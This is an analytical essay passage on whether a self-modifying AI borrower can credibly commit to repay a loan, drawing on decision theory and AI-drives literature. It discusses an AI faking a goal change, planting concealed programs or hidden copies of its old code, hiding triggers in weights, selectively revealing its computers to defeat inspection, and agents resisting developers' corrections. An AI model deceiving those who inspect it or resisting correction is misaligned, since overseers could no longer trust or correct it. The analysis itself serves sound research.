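A, the borrower in the loan example, could add a repayment rule to its code, but if it still wanted to keep the money, it would have a reason to look for a way around that constraint. If A instead changed its goals so that it preferred repaying to keeping the money, it would have no such reason. This kind of goal change is the last of the four ways to stop the regress of commitment.

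In a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro explained why constraints on self-modification are fragile. If developers denied a capable AI access to its own machine code, he argued, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve whenever rewriting the code would serve its goals. If they gave it a kind of revulsion at editing itself, it could build a second agent to run the improved code, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and edit only that layer.

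The revulsion is a new motive, but it works like a constraint because it concerns the act of editing and leaves the old goal in place. The AI can still pursue that goal in any way that doesn't involve editing. A goal change that concerns the outcome is harder to get around. For example, if A wants B to have its 15 units, A gains nothing by building a second agent that keeps them.

### Parfit's drug

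People can occasionally change their own motives too. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill his children if he refuses. The police are on their way but will take some time to arrive. Opening the safe is also dangerous, because the robber may still kill the whole family so that nobody can help the police find him. The man drinks a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber to please kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to flee.

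Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself temporarily irrational. The drug works because the robber can see its effect and because the man can't reverse it when the robber threatens him again. The drug only needs to last as long as the threat. If the robber knew it would wear off after two minutes, he would wait. Similarly, a goal change that ended the day after repayment would serve B as well as a permanent one.

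The drug also makes the man immune to the robber's threats only by stopping him from responding sensibly to anything, and Parfit accepts some risk that the man will harm himself or his children. An AI that could edit its goals precisely might avoid this risk by changing only how it responds to threats, or only how it treats one lender.

### Why agents usually protect their goals

An agent ordinarily has good reason to leave its goals alone. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent tries to bring about outcomes with higher numbers. An agent deciding whether to replace its utility function has to judge the replacement by the function it has now. For example, an agent that loves books would reject a change that made it want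 to burn them, because it expects that it would then burn them.

The same reasoning applies to A after B has lent. If A cares only about its own units, it would lose 15 of them by starting to care about B, because it would then repay. It could gain only by making the change earlier, while B was still deciding whether to lend.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting that function to always give zero. It might also delete part of a very large function to save memory. He credited a more important exception to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent can add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show the new function to a possible attacker.

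Suppose that an attacker would gain 5 units by robbing A, and that A could retaliate, which would lose A 3 units and the attacker 20. If A cared only about its own units, it would not retaliate, since this would add 3 to its losses. If A changes its goals to value each unit the attacker loses at half a unit, retaliation is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to it. The attacker can now expect to end up 15 units worse off, so he leaves A alone, and A never loses the 3 units. Omohundro added that the strategy is complicated by the need for the opponent to believe A's display of its new goals.

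The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar exception for promises. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he listed preserving one's final goals among the aims that agents with very different goals would tend to share. But he noted that an agent could miss out on good deals if its partners did not trust it to do its part. It might therefore make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal, and let others verify the change.

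### Why an AI might change its goals to win trust

This exception arises because other agents respond to an agent's goal as well as to its behaviour. A can't get the loan by keeping its old goal and deciding to act as the new one requires, because B won't lend to an unmodified A. If A changes its goal and B can see this, A ends up with 15 units instead of nothing. A's old goal counts only A's own units, so even by that goal A has a reason to make the change.

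The argument holds only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can observe its goals at least in part. An AI so powerful that nobody could help or hinder it would have no reason to make the change.

A borrower that deals with many lenders could rely on its reputation instead, but reputation protects lenders less if the borrower can rewrite itself. Suppose A cheats B in public. A can then change its goals, show the new ones to the next lender and borrow again. Because a bad reputation harms A less than it would harm a human borrower, lenders have less reason to think that fear of it will keep A honest. Once lenders know that A could easily change its goals, they may also treat a failure to do so as a sign that it plans to cheat.

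Some goal changes do more than A intends. If A made itself unable to lie, it would also find it much harder to hide information by staying silent. If honest borrowers with sound finances always say so, a lender will take silence as a sign of trouble. A could also make itself hate giving in to threats so that it resists blackmail, but this aversion is hard to specify. A shop that refuses to hand over goods without payment is also threatening to withhold something, so a badly specified aversion might stop A from buying anything.

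Competition could push the changes much further. Suppose many AIs have the same technology, there are too few resources for all of them to survive, and partners prefer whichever AI cares most about treating its partners well. Each AI then gains a little by giving up a little more of its original goal, and those that refuse to do so die out. The survivors might keep hardly any of their original goals. They would all do better to agree on a limit, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it in a way that only one favoured partner could see. This outcome depends on strong assumptions, especially that the AIs fail to enforce an agreement among themselves.

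A could show others its goals by letting them read its code, and could rewrite the code to make the goals easier to find. If it wants to keep the rest of its code private, it could let a program read all of it and report only the goals. Its past behaviour is also evidence of its goals, but this evidence is less useful if A can change them.

However, A would do even better by its old goal if it faked the change, because it would then borrow and keep all 30 units. Let d be the probability that B detects a fake and refuses to lend. Faking gives A an average of 30(1 − d) units and a genuine change gives it 15, so A prefers the genuine change only if B's inspection catches more than half of all fakes (d > 1/2). B may want more certainty than that before it lends.

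A could also make a genuine change but arrange for it to be temporary. The new A would not want its old goal back, so the old A would have to set up something that acted against the new A's wishes, such as a concealed program that restores the old goal after the loan. (How B could rule out hidden copies is a separate problem.) The new A wants B to be repaid, so it has its own reasons to search for such a program. But the search uses resources and may fail, and both the resources used and the remaining risk make the goal change less valuable to A.

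### How much A must care about B

A simple goal change would make A value B's units as well as its own. Let w be the weight that A puts on each unit B gains or loses, so that A tries to maximize

A's units + w × B's gain or loss.

If A repays, it has 15 units and B gains 5, which A values at 15 + 5w. If A keeps everything, it has 30 and B loses 10, which A values at 30 − 10w.

| Weight w | Value to A of repaying | Value to A of keeping everything |
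|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 |

Repaying is at least as good for A as keeping the money when 15 + 5w ≥ 30 − 10w, that is, when w is at least 1. At exactly 1, A is indifferent, so B can't count on being repaid. Above 1, A prefers to repay and also prefers not to revert to its old goal. For example, an A with w = 2 can foresee that it would keep the money if it reverted. By its current goal, that outcome is worth 10 and repaying is worth 25, so it would refuse to revert even if reverting were free.

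A smaller weight w on B's interests can still help if A also has a constraint, such as a rule that it must repay B. If A deletes the rule and keeps the money, it gains 15(1 − w) as measured by its new goal. With w = 0.8 the gain is 3 units, so an obstacle to deleting the rule is enough if it costs A more than 3 units to remove. For an unmodified A, the obstacle would have to cost more than 15 units to remove.

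A weight above 1 can make A return too much. The loan example lets A return only 15 units or nothing. If A could return any amount, an A with w = 2 would return all 30, because it would value each unit twice as much in B's hands as in its own. By its old goal, A would then be no better off than if it had never borrowed, so the old A would have no reason to make this change.

A narrower goal avoids this. A could go on valuing its own units but count it as a loss of 20 if B lends and does not get its 15 units back. Repaying is then worth 15 to A and keeping everything is worth 10, so A prefers to repay but does not want to pay more than it owes. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion of making it a final goal to honour commitments.

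B has to check that A's narrow goal covers what A's later versions do. If A counts it as a loss whenever B goes unpaid, reverting doesn't help, because B would still go unpaid. But if A counts a loss only when it breaks its word while it still has the narrow goal, it can restore its old goal first and then keep the money. It will want to do this, because it gains 30 units with no penalty.

### Which agents refuse to change back

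An A with w = 2 refuses to revert because it predicts what its reverted self would do and judges the result by its present goal. Some agents are designed differently. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent in a mathematical model. At each step, the agent takes an action in the world and picks the utility function it will use at the next step. It can always pick any function in the allowed set, including its current one.

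A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by the utility function it will have when they happen. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but doesn't consider that an edit will change its later choices. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts that a version of itself with different goals will act differently.

Suppose that A has changed to w = 2, B has lent, and A can now return to w = 0 for free.

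| Kind of agent | If A keeps w = 2 | If A returns to w = 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 25 | 30 | Returns |
| Ignorant | 25 | 25 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 25 | 10 | Refuses |

The hedonistic A prefers to become an agent that is pleased with 30 units. It would prefer even more to adopt a utility function that gave every outcome the top score. Everitt and colleagues proved that switching to such a function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In their model, an agent can get at most 1 unit of utility per step and discounts each successive step by a further factor of γ, which is below 1. The highest total it can expect is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9, and the switch guarantees that total whatever happens in the world.

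The ignorant A expects to repay in either case, so it sees no difference and might revert by accident. Only the realistic A is safe to lend to. For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues proved that if the agent's initial way of choosing actions is optimal, every later version it turns itself into will choose actions equally good by the original utility function. The agent may still edit itself, for instance to run faster, but it won't make an edit it expects to worsen its choices. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal way of acting involves no self-modification.

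The proof assumes that the agent's changes to itself don't affect what it observes. This assumption fails if a lender reads A's goals before deciding whether to lend, so the result doesn't conflict with the argument that A should change its goals before the loan. The result is relevant to what A does after B has lent and can no longer respond. The assumption fails again if a new party then offers A something for a further change.

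This can lead A to an outcome its original self would have hated. Suppose A has adopted w = 2, and a third agent, C, offers to give B 20 units if A will abandon its present goals and work for C without pay. A accepts, because it loses at most its own 15 units and values B's gain at 40. Both changes looked good by the goal A had at the time, but by its original goal A has lost everything.

The original A could guard against this by adding a condition that it will never change its goals again unless the change is also an improvement by its original goal. B should check whether the condition requires an improvement by the new goal as well. If it does, B is safe, because reverting after the loan is worse by the new goal. If it requires an improvement only by the original goal, it allows A to revert as soon as B has lent.

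Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and they leave out changes that someone else, such as an owner, makes to its goals. The resistance that reassures B is a problem for developers, as Everitt and colleagues point out, because a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist their attempts to correct it.

### Edits that miss part of the agent

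So far A has had one goal, stored in one place, which it could change exactly as it wished. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that the goals a neural network learns in training are instead spread across billions of parameters, and that nobody knows how to read them. Even if developers specify a clear reward, the network can learn to value something that was only correlated with it in training.

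Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned its reward by opening locked chests and used up one key on each. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let it earn more reward. When the researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

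A could make the same kind of mistake if it retrained itself to care about repaying lenders. If every lender in its practice loans sent a reminder on the due date, A might learn to repay only when reminded. It would then pass any test that included a reminder, but would keep the money if B forgot to send one.

Drift can undo an edit that worked at first. If A keeps learning after B has lent, its goals may shift without A deciding to change them. The result about realistic agents doesn't protect B from this, because it applies only to modifications that the agent chooses knowing their effects. A realistic A might stop learning in order to protect its new goal. Everitt and colleagues list this as a danger in agents whose developers want them to keep learning what to value. It could be useful for a short loan, but a borrower that stopped learning for years would get steadily worse at its work.

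An edit can also miss the part of the agent that does the editing. Suppose that A stores its goals in one file and a separate program, the updater, decides when to rewrite that file. A puts the new goal in the file, but the updater still scores possible rewrites by the old goal. While B is deciding whether to lend, the updater keeps the new goal because that goal helps A get the loan. A sincerely wants to repay B until the money arrives and the updater restores the old goal.

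A therefore has to change the updater too, and then whatever can change the updater. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that self-modification always depends on some structure that it leaves unchanged. Without that structure, nothing would determine what counts as the same system before and after the change. He represents a system as a list of numbers and uses one operation, D, to label its parts and another, U, to update it. If D and U give the same result in either order, the update has preserved the distinctions between the parts.

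For example, in a system with two parts, let the labelling D multiply the first number by 1 and the second by 2, and let the update U swap the two numbers. Starting from (1, 0), labelling and then swapping gives (0, 1), while swapping and then labelling gives (0, 2). The update has moved something from one labelled part to the other, so the labels no longer refer to the same things. Perrier proves that when the order matters, it generally also matters for any description of itself that the system builds from those labels, except where the effects cancel out.

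He concludes that either self-modification cannot reach some structure in the system, or the system can change everything, including how it identifies itself, and nothing unconditionally secures its identity or its commitments. A structure that A cannot change is useful to B if it holds the repayment goal in place, but dangerous if it is an updater that still has the old goal. If A can change everything, B may not even be able to tell which later system owes it the money.

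Perrier's argument is purely formal, and much of his conclusion follows from defining strong self-modification as modification that preserves none of the labelled parts. He says that existing self-modifying systems do not go that far. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, changes its own policies and part of the framework that evaluates them, but some of its structure stays fixed. Lenders to such systems have the more ordinary task of finding the fixed part and checking what it does.

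### Why an agent may fear the edit

An edit that can go wrong without B noticing can also go wrong without A noticing. Salib argues that an AI has much the same reason to fear a more capable version of itself as people have to fear a more capable AI. For example, an AI that makes paper clips by bending metal may have come to value the bending itself. If it retrains itself to make more paper clips, the new version may discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting. The new version would make more paper clips, but the retraining would have been a disaster for the original AI's goal of bending metal.

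Salib thinks an AI will probably understand this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can ensure that the improved version shares its goals. It would therefore choose to wait. He bases this order on how hard the three problems seem, and no one has observed an AI holding back for this reason.

Salib writes about AIs that want to become more capable, but an AI that retrains itself to make a commitment runs the same risk. Suppose a botched edit would make A lose 1,000 units by its present goal, for example by ruining its ability to do other work. If the edit fails with probability q, it is worth making only when the expected gain, 15(1 − q), is more than the expected loss, 1,000q, so q must be below about 1.5%. A cautious A might turn down the loan, even though the edit would very probably work and both sides would gain.

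After a successful change, the fear of a botched edit can also help B. If A had to retrain itself to get its old goal back, it would run that risk again, which makes reverting less attractive. B loses this protection if A has kept a copy of its old weights, since A can restore them without retraining. An updateless agent avoids the risk altogether because it keeps its word without changing its goals.

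### When both sides want a release

Suppose that after B has lent the money, both parties learn that A could pay 20 units next month if it kept the money invested until then, and B would prefer this to 15 units today. A will agree if it cares about B's gains, or if it counts a loss only when B ends up worse off than promised. But if A has made it a final goal to return exactly 15 units on the due date, it will refuse. It won't regard the refusal as a mistake, because the later payment would not satisfy its new goal.

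The remedy is to let B release A from the goal. A would then count it as a loss if B went unpaid, unless B had freely agreed to other terms. As with a deposit that A would forfeit to B, B has no reason to grant the release for little in return. But an A that still values its own units would gain from tricking or pressuring B into a release, so the goal must also make A treat any release obtained that way as invalid.

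A release clause doesn't suit a threat. In the retribution example, if A's goal let the attacker cancel the retaliation simply by asking, he would rob A and then ask. Having to pay A to cancel it would still give him reason not to attack. Retaliation would cost A 3 units and the attacker 20, so he would gladly pay A 8 to call it off. A would accept, because under its new goal it values retaliation at 7. The attacker gained 5 from the robbery, so he would end up 3 units worse off. Without a release clause, however, A would have to carry out the threat even if it later found that it had identified the wrong attacker, unless its new goal made an exception for mistakes.

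## An agent that keeps its word without being locked

If A has changed its goals, it repays because it now wants B to be paid. Some philosophers and AI researchers make the bolder claim that A could keep caring only about its own units, keep full power over its code, and still repay. If they are right, A can make a credible commitment without making anything irreversible.

Their claim contradicts the backward reasoning that led B to refuse the loan. They think A should judge the whole plan of borrowing and repaying, not only its last step.

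### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever will benefit it most from now on. A constrained maximizer keeps its side of a mutually beneficial arrangement when it expects its partners to keep theirs, even if it could gain by cheating. It doesn't restrain itself this way with partners it expects to cheat.

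Gauthier asked which disposition a self-interested agent would choose. If B can see A's disposition, B lends to a constrained maximizer, which ends with 15 units, and turns away a straightforward one, which ends with 0. Even a straightforward maximizer would therefore choose to become a constrained one. Gauthier concluded that repaying is rational too, because it expresses a disposition that is rational to have.

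Many philosophers reject that last step. It was rational for the man in Parfit's robbery case to take the drug, but that did not make it rational for him to tell the robber to kill his children. B gets its 15 units whether or not repaying is rational. The dispute still matters to B because an A that came to agree with Gauthier's critics might stop repaying.

Gauthier assumed only that people can guess a stranger's disposition better than chance, not that they can read one another perfectly. Suppose two strangers get 2/3 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if neither does, while a cheater gets 1 and the victim 0. If half of the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than cheaters only if the chance that two of them who meet will recognize each other and cooperate is more than three times the chance that one who meets a cheater will be exploited.

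In a later article, *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed a different test, under which an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. A passes this test when it repays, since it ends with 15 units and would have had 0 without the plan. Carrying out a threat usually fails the test. In the retribution example, if the attacker ignores A's threat and robs A, A loses another 3 units by retaliating and ends up worse off than if it had never threatened anyone. Under this test A should then do nothing, and an attacker who knows this can ignore the threat. An agent that follows the test therefore still needs a lock to make credible threats, though not to make credible promises.

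### McClennen's resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen considered a single agent who makes a plan knowing that it will later be tempted to drop it. Suppose B can foresee what A will do, and an escrow service charges 2 units to hold a deposit from A.

| Kind of chooser | What A does | A ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to repay but would keep the money, so B refuses | 0 |
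| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would keep the money, so it pays for escrow and repays | 13 |
| Resolute | Plans to repay and does so | 15 |

The sophisticated chooser has to use resources to protect itself against its own later choices, so it ends up with less than a resolute chooser with the same goals. McClennen took this as a reason to think resolve is rational even for an agent that cares only about results.

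A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) says that McClennen sometimes seems to mean an ability to make internal commitments, and sometimes a way of taking earlier plans into account when choosing. The difference matters to B because an internal commitment is a lock inside the agent, and B can ask what A would lose by breaking it. Only an agent that could cheat without losing anything, and still judges repaying to be the better choice, shows that a lock is unnecessary.

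### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case that tests whether such an agent is possible. A billionaire offers a man $1 million for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money will be in his account by morning, and he can keep it without drinking the toxin. He may not make a bet that would penalize him for not drinking, or hire a hypnotist to plant the intention.

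At midnight the man knows that by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and that drinking can only make him ill. Kavka concluded that he can't form the intention, however much he wants the million, because people can't intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do.

If Kavka is right, a self-interested A without a lock can't even make a sincere promise to repay. It knows that it will have no reason to repay once B has lent, and a good enough lie detector would catch it. Under Gauthier's later test, however, the man has a reason to carry out his plan, and can therefore intend to, because a day's illness with $1 million is better than no illness and no money.

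Unlike the billionaire, who pays for an intention, B needs A to act. If the man could sincerely intend at midnight to drink and then change his mind at noon, he would get the million and stay healthy. If A could do the same, it would pass any test of sincerity on the day of the loan and then keep the 30 units. B therefore has to predict what A will do on the due date, and A's present intention is only part of the evidence.

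### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put prediction at the centre of their account in *Functional Decision Theory*. In one of their cases, which comes from Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

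Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Once the traveller is in the city, paying has no good effects, so she won't pay. She already knows this in the desert, and the driver detects it and leaves her there to die.

Under functional decision theory, the traveller treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The driver's prediction depends on a model of the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they give the same answer. If the traveller's function outputs "don't pay", the driver's model of it very probably does too. She therefore compares paying after a rescue with not paying and being left behind, even when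 she is standing at the cash machine.

If the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, a traveller whose policy is to pay loses $10,990 on average (a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000), compared with $990,000 for a traveller whose policy is not to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a follower of causal decision theory who foresaw the desert would gladly bind herself to pay. If binding herself is rational, they reason, it should also be rational to act predictably as though she had done so, and then she wouldn't need a binding device.

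*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later paper on their functional decision theory, describes it as a generalization of the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain that an updateless agent first picks the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing it might observe. It then takes the action that the policy assigns to what it has observed. An updateless A sees B's money in its account, finds that its best policy was to repay if B lent, and repays.

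### A lender who predicts

Suppose that B predicts A's policy with accuracy r, whichever policy A has, and lends only if it predicts repayment. If A's policy is to repay, B predicts this correctly with probability r and A ends with 15. Otherwise B refuses and A gets nothing. If A's policy is to keep everything, A gets 30 when B makes a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − r. A's average results are therefore

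15r for repaying and 30(1 − r) for keeping.

Repaying is better when 15r > 30 − 30r, that is, when r is greater than 2/3.

| B's accuracy r | Average for a policy of repaying | Average for a policy of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 14.85 | 0.3 |

Faking a goal change was no longer worthwhile once B could catch more than half of all fakes. The threshold is higher here because this lender also turns away some honest borrowers, which makes honesty less profitable.

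The lender's predictions have to be accurate whether A's policy is to repay or to keep the money. If nine borrowers in ten repay, a lender who predicts that everyone will repay is right 90% of the time, but her predictions don't depend on A's policy. A then gets the loan either way and does best by keeping the money.

A functional decision theorist in A's position would repay B because B would probably have refused to lend to an A that didn't repay. If the lender would have lent to anyone, repaying gains A nothing, and the theory recommends keeping the 30 units (leaving aside reputation and any concern for the lender). Gauthier's constrained maximizer would still repay, since the lender has done her part.

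Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail case in which the outcome similarly depends on the predictor's accuracy. A blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to both the agent and herself unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, always refusing costs the agent $900 on average, while always paying costs $1,000. The agent therefore refuses, even in the rare case that the program is already running. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

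A lock that protects a small loan may not protect a large one, but a policy chosen in this way can protect both. If A borrows 100 units on the same terms, the two averages become 150r and 300(1 − r), so the threshold is still 2/3. A would gain more by keeping the larger loan, but would also lose more if B predicted that A had a policy of keeping the money.

### The successor of a causal decision theorist

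If A follows causal decision theory, it would keep the money, but it would also pay to bind itself not to before B makes its prediction. If B's accuracy is 0.9, A averages 3 units without binding itself and 13.5 with it, so it would pay up to 10.5 units for the binding.

A could also rewrite itself, but Soares and Fallenstein show that it would stop short of turning itself into a functional decision theorist and solving the problem for good. Suppose A rewrites its code at 9:00. Two lenders will decide at 10:00 whether to lend. Ann will read the new code just before she decides. Bill copied the old code at 8:00 and will base his prediction on that copy.

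The rewrite affects Ann's decision, so A includes a rule to repay her. Bill already has a copy of the old code, and nothing A does at 9:00 can change that copy. A reasons that the rewrite won't affect whether Bill lends and that a rule to repay him could only make it lose 15 units, so it leaves him out. But Bill can run the old code, see that A will leave him out, and refuse to lend. If the old code would have led A to include Bill, A could have had the loan.

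Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same split in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The successor leaves the $1,000 if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes it if she examined the agent that wrote the successor. The successor follows functional decision theory for predictions that its creation could influence, and causal decision theory for the rest.

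Soares and Fallenstein show how costly the exception could be. A researcher steals an AI's original source code and threatens to release a virus that would cost them $150 million each unless the AI then pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse. An AI following causal decision theory would not do so, because the researcher bases his prediction on the stolen code and the rewrite can't affect that prediction. If the AI is certain that the copy in the researcher's analysis would also decline the rewrite, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse.

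The exception hardly affects people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that almost nobody has studied a person's earlier self closely enough to predict how it would decide about such a change. But anyone who has an old version of a piece of software can run it. A lender who hears that A has reformed itself should therefore ask which version she based her prediction on, and which decision theory A followed when it wrote the new one.

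### Whether the agent would go through with it

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, which rejected it, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. *The Journal of Philosophy* later published a peer-reviewed account of the theory by Levinstein and Soares, in 2020. Schwarz imagines a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face blackmail again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the man has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it.

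Schwarz also disputes that functional decision theorists do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Functional decision theorists do better only if the comparison also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime should count this, but argues that the engineer could get much the same behaviour by building a causal decision theorist with different goals, such as concern for others or a desire for revenge.

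Schwarz objects that a functional decision theorist would keep to its policy when it shouldn't, so none of this shows that it would cheat B. The stronger reason for B to worry is that A may come to agree with Schwarz after the money arrives.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a functional decision theorist has no reason to change its theory at that point. If A's function recommended "borrow, switch to causal decision theory, then keep the money", B's model of A would very probably show this, and B would refuse. A therefore rejects the switch for the same reason it rejects keeping the money. As far as they know, their theory recommends itself in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Causal decision theory does not always recommend itself, even in fair problems.

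Other agents need not be fair. If someone offered A 100 units to give up functional decision theory while it still owed B money, A might accept, and the agent that replaced it would keep B's money. A's developers could also retrain it for reasons unrelated to the loan. And an A that merely tries to follow the theory may fail when following it would do A enough harm. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tests this with a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A person must take one of two boxes. He can see a live bomb in the left-hand box, and taking the right-hand box will cover his living room in glitter. A predictor who makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected him to take the right-hand box. Functional decision theory tells him to take the left-hand box and burn to death, because someone with a policy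 of taking that box would almost always find it empty. The essay defends this as the policy he would have committed to, but leaves open whether anyone could carry it out.

For now, B also can't work out exactly what a functional decision theorist would do. Applying the theory means working out what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give. Schwarz objects that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false statement. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of this reasoning and call that the theory's main drawback, though they note that mathematicians manage to reason about unproved claims that may turn out to be false.

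### What an early policy can't take into account

An agent that acts on a policy it chose in advance may later learn that the policy was poor. Soto argues that there is no general rule, independent of what an agent already believes, for deciding which later discoveries should affect its actions. Letting more of what it learns affect its actions makes an agent better able to correct mistakes but easier for others to exploit.

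Suppose A chose its policy believing that B's accuracy was 0.9, then learns after the loan that it was only 0.6. If A is strictly updateless, it still repays, because at 0.9 a policy of repaying was worth 13.5 and a policy of keeping the loan only 3. At 0.6, keeping would have been worth 12 and repaying 9, so A's early belief leaves it 3 units worse off on average. B benefits from this rigidity, since otherwise B would have to predict what A might learn as well as how A decides.

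Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Soto's essay that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. They can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted, which may include responding to the news. A could have chosen the policy "repay, unless I learn that B's accuracy was below 2/3". Soto agreed that it could. His point was that A has to decide on such exceptions before it knows what it will find out, and that agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. He thinks that in complex environments updateless agents would probably do worse on average, partly because they would fail to coordinate with one another. (Two of them could also lock in incompatible demands.)

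A foreseen exception can be dangerous for B too. Under the exception above, A would repay only while it believed B was a good predictor, so B would have to predict A's future opinion of B. Failing to foresee an exception can hurt both A and B. If thieves take over B's account before the due date, and A's policy is only to "return 15 units to this account", a strictly updateless A pays the thieves.

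Another commenter suggested that an agent should ignore only what it observes and act on whatever it works out by reasoning, so that it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that anyone can sharply distinguish observation from reasoning, and pointed out that agents that didn't accept the distinction could try to exploit those that did.

### What the lender must know instead

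B needs strong evidence before it can rely on A's disposition. Suppose B's accuracy is 0.8 and only 20 of every 100 borrowers have a policy of repaying. B predicts repayment for 16 of these, and also for 16 of the 80 who would cheat. Half of the borrowers who pass B's test would cheat, but B can accept at most a 1/3 chance of betrayal, so it refuses them all, including the honest ones. With an accuracy of 0.99, fewer than 4% of those who passed would cheat, and B could lend.

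Gauthier, McClennen, and Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that irreversibility isn't necessary for credible commitment. Agent A might still repay a loan even if it could cheat without penalty, and lender B would be right to lend if it could predict this. But to predict it, B needs evidence about how A makes decisions in general, what A believes about B, and whether anyone will alter A before the due date. If A is locked, B can ignore most of A's reasoning and check whether the lock will hold, which may be much easier.

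For this reason, even a functional decision theorist would sometimes pay for a lock. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such agents don't need costly binding devices holds only when others can predict them almost perfectly. When B's accuracy is 0.8, an A that always repays averages 12 units, because B wrongly refuses it one time in five. A lock that fully convinced B would raise this average to 15, so A would pay up to 3 units for it. At an accuracy of 0.99, the same lock would be worth only 0.15 units.

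## Replacing the old version and proving that no copy remains

Making A's code unalterable doesn't protect B if an earlier version of A can still access the money. Suppose A rewrites itself to repay, stores the new code on a chip that nobody can alter, and lets B read every line. But before the rewrite, it saved its old code on a rented server, along with the password to its account. B lends 10 units and A turns them into 30. The old version then starts up on the server, logs in and empties the account, leaving the new A willing to repay but without the money to do so.

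The version on the server is a hidden copy. A hidden copy is an undisclosed earlier version of the agent, or a concealed part of the new one, that can restore the old behaviour. A doesn't have to hold the copy itself. The company that owns A might have one in a backup, or another agent might keep one and start it on request.

Sometimes nobody can get rid of the old version. If the new A differs from the old one only by a repayment rule, anyone who has the new code, including B once it has inspected the code, can recreate the old A by copying everything except that rule.

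### Why reading the new code does not reveal a copy

A would show B exactly the same code whether or not it had kept a copy of its old version on another machine. If B thought before the inspection that there was an even chance of such a copy, it still thinks so afterwards and refuses to lend. Careful inspection can at best reveal a trick inside the new version itself, and perhaps not even that if the trick is a hidden trigger in a neural network's weights.

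A could also offer B its computer's logs. B could compare them with the code and with A's behaviour, and might conclude that A ran the agreed program. But B can't tell from the logs whether A also ran something else, because A decides which computers to reveal.

To rule out other programs, B has to know how much computing power A has. If A has 100 processors and the agreed program needs 60, B could set puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, and that keep the other 40 busy. But A might have more processors than B knows about, or a faster way of solving the puzzles. An agent that spends all its spare computing power on puzzles also has none left to defend itself. And a copy stored on a disk doesn't need a processor until it is started, so A can start it after the puzzles stop.

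### Systems that keep every old version

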